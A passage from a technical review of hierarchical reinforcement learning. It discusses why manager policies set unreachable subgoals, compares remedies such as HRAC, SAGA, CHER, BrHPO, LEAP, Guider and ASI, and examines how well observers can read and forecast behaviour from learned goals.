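Impossible goals are probably easier to anticipate in a raw-state space. A designer with a map of the maze can work out which positions are inside walls, and those positions stay the same throughout training. In a latent space, the encoder determines which goals match real states, so a goal that matches a real state now may match none after the encoder changes.

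A small latent space, however, can leave the critic fewer combinations to learn about than a full-state space. HAC's managers learned to set unrealistic goals even though their goals were raw states, so using raw states does not solve the problem. None of the experiments above compares how often the same manager sets unreachable goals in a latent space and in a raw one.

### In what sense are the goals adversarial?

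Researchers sometimes describe goals as adversarial, but they use the word in several ways. In *State-Conditioned Adversarial Subgoal Generation*, it refers to a technique borrowed from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns by competing with another. The technique trains the manager to produce goals that suit the current worker and is meant to make those goals more reachable. Hwang and colleagues cite HAC as an example of "adversarially generated goals that are challenging yet achievable", but HAC has no competing network and is not designed to reward the manager for defeating the worker.

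Errors in the critic can also lead a manager to set goals the worker cannot reach. The manager's policy is trained to output goals that the critic rates highly, so it tends to find goals that the critic overrates. These goals resemble adversarial examples in image recognition, where someone alters a picture until a network misclassifies it.

Conflicting incentives between the manager and worker are a separate issue. When the manager in the earlier example asks for 8 units instead of 4, its own reward rises, but the worker ends up further from its goal and earns less. The manager does not benefit from the worker missing the goal, and would earn even more if the worker could cover all 8 units. The conflict can also run the other way, as when a worker collects reward near the origin of a latent space without approaching its goal.

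### Escaping later penalties by failing early

Gürtler and colleagues describe a case in which the manager could benefit when the worker misses a goal. In HAC, the manager normally receives a reward of −1 for each choice until the robot reaches the final target. A failed test brings a reward of −*H*, but its discount of 0 removes later penalties from the critic's estimate, even though the robot still has to continue.

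If the remaining journey is long enough, or the worker is likely to miss a later goal, failing a test immediately can appear to incur a smaller total penalty than continuing. With *H* = 10, six ordinary choices followed by a failed test incur a total penalty of 16, while failing at once incurs only 10. The manager could therefore avoid the other penalties by choosing an infeasible goal straight away. Failed tests are the only records of such a goal, so they alone determine its value.

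To remove this incentive, Gürtler and colleagues add the estimated value of the next state to the penalty for a failed test. The manager's estimated return then includes the rewards expected over the rest of the episode as well as the penalty.

However, HAC's critic also limits the incentive. Levy and colleagues restrict its output to values between −*H* and 0, so it can't represent a total penalty greater than *H*. The table shows the values for two journeys, one with 6 more penalties of −1 and one with 15 more. It assumes that *H* is 10, that a failed test leaves the robot where it started, and that there is no discounting on ordinary steps.

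| Rule | 6 penalties left: continue | 6 penalties left: fail now | 15 penalties left: continue | 15 penalties left: fail now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs stop after a failed test, no limit on values | −6 | −10 | −15 | −10 |
| Costs stop after a failed test, values limited to −10 (HAC) | −6 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Later costs still count, no limit on values (Gürtler and colleagues) | −6 | −16 | −15 | −25 |

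With HAC's limit, failing early never scores better than continuing, but on the longer journey the two score the same. The critic therefore can't distinguish an infeasible goal from a sensible first step towards a distant target, so the manager has no clear reason to choose the sensible step. Levy and colleagues see an advantage in the limit, because the critic doesn't need to learn precise values for states far from the target.

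Gürtler and colleagues removed the lower limit because true values can fall below −*H* once later penalties are counted. Removing it without counting those penalties would have made failing early look strictly better on long journeys. They present this problem as a reason for their design but report no experiment in which a manager learned to fail on purpose.

Stopping counting rewards after a missed goal can discourage or encourage failure, depending on the rewards still to come. Hwang and colleagues also stop counting there, but their manager receives a return of zero for choosing the missed goal and loses all future returns. This discourages failure if those returns would have been positive, but would encourage it if each remaining step gave a reward of −1.

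Even a manager that learned to fail early would be doing so to avoid later penalties, not necessarily to defeat its worker, and any other way to stop the penalties for the same loss of reward would work equally well. To test for something closer to intent, researchers could offer a manager two goals that lead to the same task reward, one that the worker reaches and one that it misses. A manager trained only on the task reward should have no lasting preference between them. If it consistently chose the goal the worker missed, and errors in the critic could not explain the choice, that would be evidence that it favoured failure for its own sake. No published study appears to have measured this.

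## How can managers be kept to reachable goals, and at what price?

Hierarchical actor-critic discourages unreachable goals by testing some of the manager's goals and penalising the manager when the worker fails to reach them. Later methods limit how far away a goal can be, train the manager to imitate goals that suit the worker, or add the worker's reward to the manager's. Others restrict the manager to a learned space of plausible goals. All of these methods can lead the manager to set goals too close to the agent's current state, because nearby goals are the easiest to reach.

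### Limiting goals to nearby places

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HRAC, the extension of HIRO mentioned earlier. HRAC penalises the manager for any goal more than *c* steps away, where *c* is the goal interval. It counts the fewest steps in which any policy could get there on average. By this measure, a point just behind a wall can be far away. The ideal penalty is

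η max( *d*/*c* − 1, 0 ),

where *d* is the number of steps and η is a weight. If *c* is 10, a goal 8 steps away costs nothing and one 15 steps away costs 0.5η.

Computing *d* exactly is often as hard as training an ideal worker, so HRAC only learns whether a goal is within *c* steps. For the ant, HRAC divides the floor into squares one unit wide and records, for each pair of visited squares, whether the ant has ever gone from one to the other within *c* steps. A neural network then learns to turn each position into a code of 32 numbers. Training pushes the codes for two squares to within 1 of each other if the ant has made that trip, and to at least 1.2 apart if it hasn't. The manager receives a penalty when the codes for its goal and the ant's position are more than 1 apart.

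The table combines evidence from every version of the worker and reflects the best performance of any of them, so a goal stays allowed even if the current worker can no longer reach it.

The penalty comes from a network, so its gradient can be used to adjust the manager's goals until they are acceptable. Zhang and colleagues also tried subtracting 1 from the manager's reward for each distant goal, but this worked less well. Replacing HRAC's learned table with a perfect one from the simulator made little difference, so errors in the learned table did little harm on these tasks.

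In five runs per method, HRAC learned faster than HIRO and reached better final results on three ant tasks, but it only matched HIRO in a simple grid maze with a reward at every step. A longer version of the work, *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning*, plotted the managers' goals in the ant maze and found far fewer of them inside walls with HRAC than with HIRO. It also reports gains on two robot-arm tasks, but there the manager's output moved the gripper directly for several steps. Because those agents had no trained worker, the results show little about whether one could follow the goals.

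### What the optimality proof assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the limit does not lower the best achievable performance. Suppose the manager's best goal is 30 steps away and *c* is 10. An ideal worker follows a shortest path and covers a third of it in those 10 steps. If the manager had instead chosen the point 10 steps along that path, the worker would have taken the same 10 actions, so a nearby goal can replace any distant one.

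The proof assumes an ideal worker, an environment without randomness, and a way to get from any state to any other. The last condition fails in irreversible tasks such as Ant Fall. The proof also doesn't cover goals inside walls, because they correspond to no state.

Limiting goals to what an ideal worker could reach can reduce how far the actual worker travels. In the earlier example, the worker covered three quarters of the distance requested, up to 4 units per goal interval. If an ideal worker could also cover at most 4 units, a strict limit would rule out any request above 4. The ant would then cover only 3 units per interval, although a request for 5⅓ would have made it cover 4. This loss lasts until the worker improves. HRAC penalizes unreachable goals but doesn't ban them, so its manager can still set exaggerated goals if the critic predicts a large enough gain.

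The longer version extends the analysis to random environments. Suppose a distant goal takes the ant to place A 80% of the time and to place B otherwise. A restricted manager can imitate this by asking for A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. But if each of those requests also goes wrong 20% of the time, the ant reaches A with a probability of only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. The mismatch is 0.12. If μ is the largest such mismatch in the environment, the paper's bound on the loss in return simplifies to

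μ*cR*max / [ 2(1 − γ)² ].

With *c* = 10 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 50,000μ*R*max. Returns in this analysis lie between 0 and 1,000*R*max, so the bound is uninformative once μ reaches 0.02. In experiments, however, HRAC's final results on Ant Gather and Ant Maze barely changed when Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the ant's position at every step, with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 units.

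### Imitating goals that suit the worker

*State-Conditioned Adversarial Subgoal Generation* introduced SAGA, which trains the manager and a second network, the discriminator, adversarially. Given a state and a goal, the discriminator estimates the probability that the goal came from HIRO's relabelling rather than from the manager. The manager learns to choose goals that its critic rates highly and that the discriminator classifies as relabelled.

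The paper treats relabelled goals as known to be reachable. This is a little too strong, because HIRO chooses goals that explain the ant's actions, and the ant may never have reached them. The manager therefore learns from the discriminator which goals fit the worker's behaviour, and these are usually reachable.

SAGA builds on HRAC and keeps its distance penalty. The table shows the success rate after five million steps, averaged over ten runs, and then the average distance between the goal and the ant's position at the end of the goal interval. The paper does not give that distance for HIRO with a discriminator.

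| System | Ant Maze | Ant Maze, sparse reward | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 54%, 10.7 | 29%, 14.1 | 0%, 9.4 | 1%, 11.4 |
| HIRO with discriminator | 58% | 72% | 0% | 11% |
| HRAC | 83%, 3.4 | 75%, 4.4 | 6%, 5.0 | 11%, 4.1 |
| SAGA | 93%, 2.8 | 92%, 2.1 | 72%, 2.6 | 47%, 2.5 |

HIRO's figure of 14.1 in the sparse maze was reported as 14.14, with no variation between runs. This matches the longest request possible under HIRO's limit of 10 units along each floor axis, which is √200, or about 14.14 units. This would happen if the manager always asked for the longest diagonal move and the ant made no net progress.

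The distance penalty accounts for most of the reduction in missed distance, but reachable goals can still be the wrong ones. On Ant Push, HRAC's goals tended to lead the ant straight towards the target, which jams the block. Adding only the discriminator to HIRO also failed, with 0% success. Only the penalty and discriminator together worked well. When the discriminator was given the goal without the state, success fell from 72% to 58%, probably because a sensible goal depends on where the ant and the block are.

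Varying the discriminator's weight between 0.0005 and 0.0015 had little effect. According to the paper, a much larger weight could slow the manager's learning and reduce exploration, because the manager would mostly copy goals that fit what the worker already does.

### Rewarding the manager for the worker's success

CHER, a method by Kreidieh and colleagues, trains the manager to maximise its own task return plus λ times the worker's return. The gradient passes from the worker's reward and critic back to the goal, so the manager learns how to change a goal to make it easier to reach. Feudal networks block such gradients so that goals don't lose their meaning. CHER avoids part of this problem because its extra gradient comes from the reward for reaching goals.

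The same example of a worker that covers three quarters of each request shows why the weight matters. Suppose the task gives one unit of reward per unit travelled east, and the worker's return is simply minus the distance left at the end. The manager's total is then:

| Distance requested | Distance covered | Distance left | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
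| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 5⅓ | 4 | 1⅓ | 4 | 2⅔ | −1⅓ |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −12 |

Without the extra term, a goal of 5⅓ scores no higher than a goal of 8 for the manager. With λ = 1, 5⅓ scores higher, so the manager stops setting exaggerated goals and the ant loses no speed. Once λ passes 3 in this example, as with λ = 4, the manager's best goal is for the ant to stay still.

The experiments used much smaller weights, from 0.005 to 0.02, though the right size depends on the scale of the two rewards. In ten runs on Ant Gather, CHER scored 4.10, compared with 3.04 for the same hierarchy with λ = 0. On a simulated highway, where automated cars had to smooth out stop-and-go traffic, it scored 4,546 against 3,852. Larger weights slowed or stopped training on Ant Gather without noticeably improving the worker's return.

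Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2020) describe a four-room maze in a blog post about the method. The standard hierarchy got the ant to the two neighbouring rooms but never to the diagonally opposite one. It sent the ant straight towards the target and into the walls.

### Penalising the proportion left

BrHPO, a system by Luo and colleagues, uses the reachability ratio, which is the distance to the goal at the end of the goal interval divided by the distance at the start. It adds this ratio as a penalty when it updates the manager's policy and also subtracts it from the worker's reward. The manager's critic still learns from the task reward alone, so the penalty doesn't distort its estimates of how useful a goal is.

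In the example above, the ratio is 0.25 for any request up to 5⅓ units and 0.5 for a request of 8. It discourages exaggerated requests without favouring a goal 1 unit away over one 5 units away, whereas CHER's penalty is smaller for the closer goal. Its flaw is that Luo and colleagues define it as 0, the best possible score, for a goal at the agent's current position, so only the task reward gives the manager a reason to set any other goal.

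Luo and colleagues support the penalty with a bound on how far the learned hierarchy can fall short of the best one. With a discount of 0.99 and a goal interval of ten steps, this bound is at least 72,000 times the largest one-step reward, even if both policies are ideal and the worker meets every goal. But two returns can differ by at most 200 times that reward, so the bound doesn't usefully limit the shortfall. The experiments are better evidence. With five runs per method, BrHPO did better than HIRO, CHER and other baselines on a range of maze and robot-arm tasks.

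### Searching a space of plausible states

A learned goal space can also help by leaving out goals that match no real state. *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2019) tested this with LEAP, which replaces the manager with a planner. The worker learns a value function that estimates how close it will get to a goal in a given number of steps. The planner looks for a chain of goals that ends at the target, with each goal reachable from the one before it.

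LEAP scores a chain of goals by the worker's largest miss on any one of them. Suppose the worker would miss the three goals in one chain by 0.1, 0.1 and 2 units, and those in another by 0.8 each. The first chain has the smaller total, 2.2 against 2.4, but it contains a step the worker probably can't make. LEAP chooses the second because its largest miss is 0.8 rather than 2. Nasiriany and colleagues found that this rule worked better than adding up the misses.

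When observations are images, the planner must choose more than 10,000 numbers to specify three goals, and almost all combinations are meaningless. LEAP therefore searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder trained on random images from the environment. Training pushes the codes of real images towards a bell curve centred on zero, so LEAP penalises codes far from zero. For example, with two-number codes, the unweighted penalty is 0.25 for (0.5, 0.5) and 16 for (4, 4).

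Nasiriany and colleagues also ran the planner directly on pixels, in a test where the agent had to go around a U-shaped wall. The value function gave the resulting goals high values, but the images did not show possible situations, and the agent ended much further from the target than it did with latent goals. The planner had exploited errors in the value function, as a manager can exploit errors in its critic. When the planner searched the latent space, its goals were recognisable positions along a route around the wall. The test is good evidence that a learned space can keep goals valid, but it compares latent goals with images, not with *x*,*y* coordinates.

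LEAP also did well when a robot arm had to push a puck into place and then move its hand elsewhere. It got the puck within 10 cm of its target after 400,000 steps, while the next best method needed about five times as many. In an ant task with a long wall, LEAP was the only method to reach the target, and HIRO did not attempt the detour. But the detour lowers the total reward that HIRO maximises, whereas LEAP plans only for where the ant ends up. This difference in objectives may explain as much of the result as the goals do.

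### Learning what is reachable from here

LEAP's latent space indicates whether a state is plausible, but not whether the worker can reach it from where it is. Shin and Kim, in *Guide to Control*, build that information into the space. Their system, Guider, uses recorded behaviour to learn a distribution over the latent codes of the places an agent reaches *c* steps after a given state. This distribution, called the prior, depends on the current state, so at a corridor's east end it should favour goals near that end.

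The manager maximises its critic's estimate minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its goal distribution and the prior. If both are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is 0.5 when their means are one unit apart and 4.5 when they are three units apart. The manager can still choose an unusual goal, but the critic's estimate for it must be correspondingly higher.

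Removing the prior reduced performance on all three tasks that Shin and Kim tested, with four runs each:

| Task | With prior | Without prior |
|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze | 80.8 | 57.0 |
| Picking up and placing an object, mixed data | 33.2 | 20.2 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen, partial data | 70.4 | 38.9 |

Without the prior, the manager often chose goals that were too far away or in invalid places. Guider's other safeguard, a critic trained to estimate the value of choices missing from the data conservatively, mattered less. In the large maze, removing it lowered the score only to 78.5.

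In the maze, Guider still relies on coordinates that a designer chose. Its encoder compresses the robot's position, and a decoder turns the manager's code back into a position for the worker. The learned space adds information about which positions are nearby. Guider performed only slightly worse when the code was passed directly to the worker.

### When safe goals are too close

When goals are closer, the manager needs more of them to cover the same distance, and with a fixed goal interval the agent can run out of time. The ant's route through HIRO's maze is about 48 units long along the middle of the corridor, and an episode allows 50 goals at ten-step intervals. The ant has time to spare with goals 2 units away, but with goals half a unit away it travels only 25 units, about half of the route, even if the worker reaches every goal.

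A longer goal interval allows more distant goals. In its large maze, Guider scored 77.5, 80.8, 79.3 and 73.8 with intervals of 25, 50, 75 and 100 steps. Shin and Kim suggest that short intervals lose some of the benefit of planning on a slower timescale, while long ones lead to goals the worker struggles to reach. The differences are fairly small relative to the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 4.6 at the best setting.

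Keeping managers to reachable goals also limits exploration. HRAC's table covers only visited squares, SAGA's relabelled goals come from old experience, and Guider's prior comes from recordings, so these methods have no record showing that an unvisited place is reachable. Luo and colleagues argue that a manager that adapts too much to a weak worker can keep the agent near its starting position.

In *Enhancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Subgoal Graph Learning*, Zhang and Xing (2026) address this with ASI, which uses short, familiar steps to reach the edge of the explored area. ASI learns a latent space with the same kind of losses as HESS and divides it into cells. It records the fewest steps the agent has taken between each pair of cells and builds a graph from these records. The graph can combine parts of different episodes, so it may contain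 a route the agent has never travelled from start to finish.

In some episodes, ASI finds the cell furthest from the start and gives the worker goals a short way ahead on the route to it. Once the agent gets close, ASI switches to goals in rarely visited cells nearby. In the ant tasks, these exploratory episodes make up 20% of the total at first and 40% later. Setting this share too high slowed exploration in a test, because the agent became worse at reaching the goals on the way.

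ASI also trains both policies to imitate the graph's routes. The manager learns to choose points further along a route, and the worker learns to respond to a distant goal as it would to a nearer one on the same route. If the goal is around a corner, for example, the worker learns to head for the corner first. This makes more distant goals reachable, so the manager can choose them.

With five runs per method, ASI clearly beat HRAC, HESS and LESSON in two long mazes. In a four-room maze it finished about level with HRAC, but HRAC learned slightly faster and more steadily with *x*,*y* goals. Removing the imitation barely changed how much of an S-shaped maze the agent explored but greatly reduced success. Reaching new places therefore did not by itself teach the agent to return to them reliably. Zhang and Xing acknowledge that the routes can become invalid when objects move, as in Ant Push.

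### Which remedies need a good measure of distance?

The methods judge reachability by different evidence, and most also need a distance that reflects how hard it is to get somewhere.

| System | Evidence of reachability | Distance or space it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| HRAC | Best of all past workers | Steps between squares of chosen coordinates |
| SAGA | Goals that fit the present worker | None in the discriminator, but it keeps HRAC's penalty |
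| CHER | Present worker's return | Distance in the worker's reward |
| BrHPO | Present worker's progress | Distance in the worker's reward, as a ratio |
| LEAP | Worker's value function | A distance set by the task, and an encoder for valid states |
| Guider | Recorded behaviour | Steps in the recordings, and coordinates to check success |
| ASI | Shortest recorded links | Steps between cells of a learned space |

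The methods differ when, for example, the ant stands against a thin wall and the manager sets a goal one unit away on the other side. The worker makes no progress and ends one unit short. With straight-line distance, CHER penalises this goal less than a distant one that the ant misses by 4 units after a long and useful run. BrHPO's ratio is 1, which correctly indicates no progress. HRAC penalises the goal if no past worker got round the wall within *c* steps.

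HRAC's method depends on having few coordinates. A 24-by-24 maze has 576 unit squares, which form about 332,000 pairs. If HRAC also divided each of HIRO's 13 other goal variables into two ranges, there would be 4.7 million cells and 22 trillion pairs. HRAC stores only visited cells, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a complete table would be impractical in very large state spaces. They suggest compressing the states first, which is close to what ASI does.

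The scale of a learned space can also change during training. If an encoder stretches every distance tenfold, CHER's penalty grows tenfold too. In the earlier example, a weight of 1 would act like a weight of 10, and the manager's best goal would be for the ant to stay still. BrHPO's ratio would not change, because both distances grow by the same factor. But the ratio would still be misleading if the encoder placed points on opposite sides of a wall close together. Luo and colleagues tested BrHPO only with a fixed goal map, so their results don't show how well it works while an encoder is still learning.

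## What can an observer read from each kind of goal?

An observer can use the manager's goals to predict what the agent is about to do only if a person can understand those goals and the worker roughly follows them. Published figures mostly address whether the goals are understandable, and few experiments have measured whether the worker follows them.

### A clear goal can be a poor forecast

Suppose a manager sets goals as changes in an ant's *x* position and has learned to use them as signals. To make the worker run, it sets a goal of +10, and the ant runs 3 units east before the next goal. The goal is easy to understand as "ten units east", but an observer who takes it literally will expect the ant to end up 7 units farther east than it does.

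An observer could correct this with records of past goals and outcomes, because +10 always leads to +3. However, if the manager sets a goal of +10 at every decision, the observer could predict the next 3 units from the ant's past movements alone. The goal becomes informative only if it varies with the behaviour, for example if the manager sets +10 to make the ant run and +2 to make it stop.

A latent goal can be useful for predicting behavior even if an observer can't interpret it. Nobody can tell what (0.3, −0.8) means by looking at it, but if records show that the ant goes to the exit every time the manager outputs it, an observer can use it to predict that the ant will go there again.

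| Goal | What follows | Readable as stated? | Accurate if taken literally? | Useful with past records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = +4 | The ant moves 4 units | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *x* = +10 | The ant always moves 3 units | Yes | No | Yes, if other goals lead to other behaviour |
| *x* = +10 | The ant moves anywhere from 0 to 10 units | Yes | No | Barely |
| (0.3, −0.8) | The ant always goes to the exit | No | Has no literal reading | Yes |

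### Drawing HIRO's goals

An observer can read HIRO's goals without a network to interpret them, because adding the manager's requested change to the current state gives a target pose. Nachum and colleagues draw this pose in blue near the ant as it pushes a block aside. They raised the drawing above the ant's real target height to make it visible.

The drawing can still mislead a viewer about how much each part of the goal affects the worker's reward. Suppose the manager sets a goal that requires the ant to move 4 units east and change one joint angle by 0.3. The distance to the goal is √(4² + 0.3²), or about 4.011. Correcting the joint immediately would improve the worker's reward by only 0.011, while the same correction would improve it by 0.3 once the ant reached the target location. A viewer should therefore expect the ant to approach that location well before it adopts the pose.

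A goal's location can also poorly predict where the worker will go. In one maze in *State-Conditioned Adversarial Subgoal Generation*, HIRO's ant missed its goals by an average of 10.7 units. An observer could easily have understood a drawing of those goals but would have been badly misled about where the ant was going. The published HIRO drawing comes from a successful run, so it doesn't show how common such misses are.

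Zhang and colleagues note that straight-line distance is also a poor measure of the worker's progress. A goal that looks close in a drawing may therefore require a long detour.

### Matching feudal goals to places in a game

A feudal goal is a direction in a latent space, so an observer can't draw it as a target pose. To interpret the goals in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, Vezhnevets and colleagues searched the agent's own play. For each time step, they found the later state whose direction from the current state, in latent space, was closest to the goal. They then counted how often each state was the best match.

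Some states best matched the manager's goals much more often than others, and these were useful waypoints to the key. Two of them roughly corresponded to the ladder and the key, which earlier researchers had chosen by hand as goals. This suggests that the manager had learned to direct the worker towards sensible places.

However, the search always finds a best match, even when no match is good. If the goal is (1, 0) and the later states lie in the directions (0.6, 0.8), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the cosines are 0.6, 0 and −1. The search picks the first state, although its direction is 53 degrees from the goal's. The plot shows how often the search picked each state but not how close the matches were.

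The procedure also does not limit the search to the next ten steps, the period over which each goal determines the worker's reward. A waypoint could therefore match a goal that the manager replaced long before the agent reached it. And a state that lies alone in one part of the latent space could be matched to many different goals because no other states are nearby.

One could test for this by shuffling the goals among the time steps and repeating the count. Any peaks that remained would reflect the layout of the latent space more than the manager's choices.

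### Holding a goal fixed

Changing a goal and watching what the worker does gives stronger evidence. In *Seaquest*, where the player controls a submarine, Vezhnevets and colleagues recorded the manager's goals during play, sampled one and gave it to the worker for an entire episode. They averaged the submarine's image over the episode's frames to make a heat map of its position. Different goals kept the submarine in different areas, and one made it surface for air.

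A similar test in the water maze used randomly generated goals, each held fixed for 200 steps. Each goal produced a different path from the same starting point. These paths show a range of behaviours that goals can trigger in the worker, although the manager might never have set those goals.

Both tests show that the worker responds to its goal, but the plots show only positions in the game, so we can't tell from them whether the worker moves the latent state in the requested direction. The worker also learned from the task reward and could see the screen, so some of its skill in swimming up for air may not have come from the goal.

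A fixed goal may also make the worker's behaviour look more distinct than it is in normal play. The network adds the last ten goals, each of length one. Ten identical goals give a sum of length 10, while five goals in one direction and five at a right angle give a sum of length about 7.1. The worker's action scores grow in proportion to this length. If the worker had two possible actions and chose the preferred one with a probability of 88% at length 7.1, increasing only the length to 10 would raise that probability to about 94%.

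The choice of examples could add to this impression, because a few clearly different heat maps don't show how many other goals would produce similar or aimless behaviour.

*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) makes a similar comparison for planning problems on networks. In a task about spreading influence, one latent goal led the worker to target large central hubs, while another led it to focus on a dense group of smaller nodes. A person can describe these strategies after seeing them, but according to the paper, the goals are learned abstractions, not a vocabulary people designed for controlling the system.

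### Does the goal refer to the ant or the block?

An observer can also test the goal map directly by changing one part of an observation and measuring how far the resulting code moves. Nachum and colleagues did this in their second 2018 paper and found that their encoder gave more weight to a block than to the ant pushing it through a U-shaped corridor. The observations included the coordinates of both.

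The experiment used observations from four moments in a successful run. One set of copies had only the ant's coordinates altered, and another had only the block's. Both changes affected the code near the start of the episode, but later, changing the block's coordinates had a much larger effect. This fits the task reward, which depends mainly on where the block is.

As a simplified example, suppose the code equals the block's position plus 0.2 times the ant's position. Moving the block then changes the code five times as much as moving the ant the same distance, so reaching a goal 3 units further along mainly means moving the block. An observer who assumed that the code tracked the ant would misread the goal.

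The test shows what the encoder measures, but not which goals the manager chooses or whether the worker reaches them. Changing the coordinates separately can also produce states that never occur in the task, such as an ant inside a wall.

The same paper compares the shapes of several learned spaces. When the ant walked through a U-shaped maze, the codes from the paper's encoder traced nearly the same path as the ant's *x* and *y* coordinates, even when the encoder received overhead images. An observer could locate a goal in the maze by its position along that path, without knowing what either axis meant. The spaces learned by a variational autoencoder and by Embed to Control did not resemble the maze in this way. All the encoders in this comparison learned from the experience of an already trained policy, which is easier than learning while the agent explores.

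### Pictures of Director's goals

Director's world model can decode latent goals into images, which Hafner and colleagues placed beside the frames the agent saw. In one ant maze, the manager first set a purple wall in the middle as the goal, then the reward object, and then a brown wall behind the object, which led the ant to step onto the object. The manager set more intermediate goals early in training and chose more distant ones as the worker improved.

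The images from other tasks varied in how much they revealed:

| Task | What the decoded goals showed | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter | More wood, stone and tools in the inventory, and a small cave or island as night fell | Collected wood and made a pickaxe and a sword |
| *Pong* | A higher score | Outplayed its opponent |
| DeepMind Lab, collecting objects | Good objects | Reached them whatever the wall textures |
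| Walker | A forward-leaning body with both feet off the ground, and a shifting floor pattern | Stood up and walked |
| Humanoid | An extended pose with open arms | Made energetic jumps forward |

The *Pong* goal is easy to read and shows roughly what the result will be, but not how the paddle will move. In the humanoid task, someone who saw only the decoded image might expect the robot to stretch out its arms and hold that pose. Hafner and colleagues note that the latent goal can also include velocity, which a still image cannot show. Two goals that look identical could therefore lead to different movements.

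In the object-collecting task, the worker reached the objects even when the wall textures in the goal image did not match those around it. Hafner and colleagues interpret this as the worker focusing on the achievable parts of the goal. This behaviour is useful, but an observer cannot tell from the goal image in advance which parts the worker will ignore.

*Hierarchical Goal Abstractions via Learned Subset Relations* identifies a related problem with using observations as goals, which can be too concrete (requiring every pixel to match) or too ambiguous. The paper proposes a learned space that orders goals from concrete to abstract, and agents using it did better than agents limited to observations as goals. Such a space might help an observer tell whether a goal is one exact view of a balloon or any view of one.

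### Plausible pictures of impossible goals

A clear picture may show an impossible goal. One network turns the manager's combination of symbols into a latent goal, and another turns that goal into an image. Both networks learned from situations the agent had experienced, and neither checks whether a new combination could occur.

Suppose one symbol stands for the agent's room and another for whether a door is open. The agent can enter room B only while the door is open, and the door then stays open. The manager can still combine "room B" with "door closed", and the networks may produce a convincing image of this impossible situation. Real codes are unlikely to separate facts this neatly, but the same problem can arise.

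This risk is an inference from Director's design, and Hafner and colleagues did not test it. They acknowledge, however, that the manager has no information that its choices correspond to states. Training encourages the goal autoencoder to use all its codes, which may leave fewer meaningless combinations but does not rule them out.

The pictures may also be least reliable when the agent explores. The manager's exploration bonus favours rare states, and the image decoder has trained on few of those, so an observer may get a blurred or misleading picture even when the goal is possible.

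### Goals that are readable by design

Designers can also choose goals that people already understand. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists hierarchical policies as one kind of interpretable policy and includes a 2019 system whose goals are descriptions in human language. Such methods can require extra work from people. For example, one approach in the survey depends on a predefined function that converts images into symbols.

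In *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis*, Zadem, Mover and Nguyen (2023) tried to learn readable goals without dividing the environment by hand. In their system, GARA, a goal is a region such as "the top-left corner, moving right". Each region has a lower and an upper limit for each state variable.

GARA divides regions according to where the worker can go from them. Let *R*ₖ(*G*, *G′*) be the set of states the agent reaches after *k* steps if it starts anywhere in region *G* and the worker aims for region *G′*. GARA looks for a division in which

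*R*ₖ(*G*, *G′*) lies entirely inside *G′* or entirely outside it.

GARA splits a region if the worker reaches *G′* from only some starting points in it. In one of the paper's examples, going right leads to one room from the upper part of a region but not from the lower part, so GARA separates the two parts.

### How GARA splits a region

*Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Set-Based Reachability Analysis*, a longer paper by Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, describes GARA in detail. GARA starts with the whole state space as one region and separates the states it has visited often from the rest. It also trains a neural network to predict where the agent will be after *k* steps. Once the network's errors have stabilised, a formal verification tool called Ai2 calculates a range that contains all the network's predictions for a given starting region.

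GARA then checks how much of this range overlaps the target. If nearly all or almost none of it does, GARA keeps the starting region whole. Otherwise it cuts the region in half and checks each half.

Suppose an agent in a corridor moves exactly 5 units right in *k* steps. The starting region runs from 0 to 8 and the target from 8 to 16. With illustrative thresholds of 90% and 10%, GARA would make these checks:

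| Starting positions | Positions after *k* steps | Share in the target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 5 to 13 | 63% | Split |
| 0 to 4 | 5 to 9 | 25% | Split |
| 4 to 8 | 9 to 13 | 100% | Keep, reaches the target |
| 0 to 2 | 5 to 7 | 0% | Keep, does not reach it |
| 2 to 4 | 7 to 9 | 50% | Split |
| 2 to 3 | 7 to 8 | 0% | Keep, does not reach it |
| 3 to 4 | 8 to 9 | 100% | Keep, reaches the target |

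The agent needs to start at 3 or beyond, and GARA has found that boundary. Zadem and colleagues describe the result as a graph in which the nodes are regions and links run from each region to those the worker can reach from it. An observer can therefore read the goal and look up whether the worker should be able to reach it.

This forecast is still approximate. The verification tool covers every prediction the network makes for a region, but those predictions may not match the agent's behavior. The thresholds also allow some misses, and the worker may change after GARA draws the boundaries.

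### What readable regions cost

In a U-shaped maze, GARA's average success rate over 20 runs approached that of a hierarchy with hand-made regions. Zadem and colleagues' version of HIRO did not learn the task in the same time. The agent received a reward only at the exit, which makes the task harder for HIRO than its original maze, which had a distance reward. GARA's regions also helped when transferred to a maze with four rooms, whereas transferring HIRO's manager did not help HIRO.

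In pictures from one randomly selected run, GARA first separates the left half of the maze, then marks out the top-left corner with movement to the right, and finally divides the right half around the exit. The random choice avoids favoring the neatest result, but other runs may have produced different regions.

The mazes had only four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. For more complex robots, *Reconciling Spatial and Temporal Abstractions for Goal Representation* (Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, 2024) introduced STAR, which adds a level between the manager and the worker. The manager chooses a region every 30 steps, and the middle level chooses a specific point every 10 steps. The worker earns reward for approaching that point.

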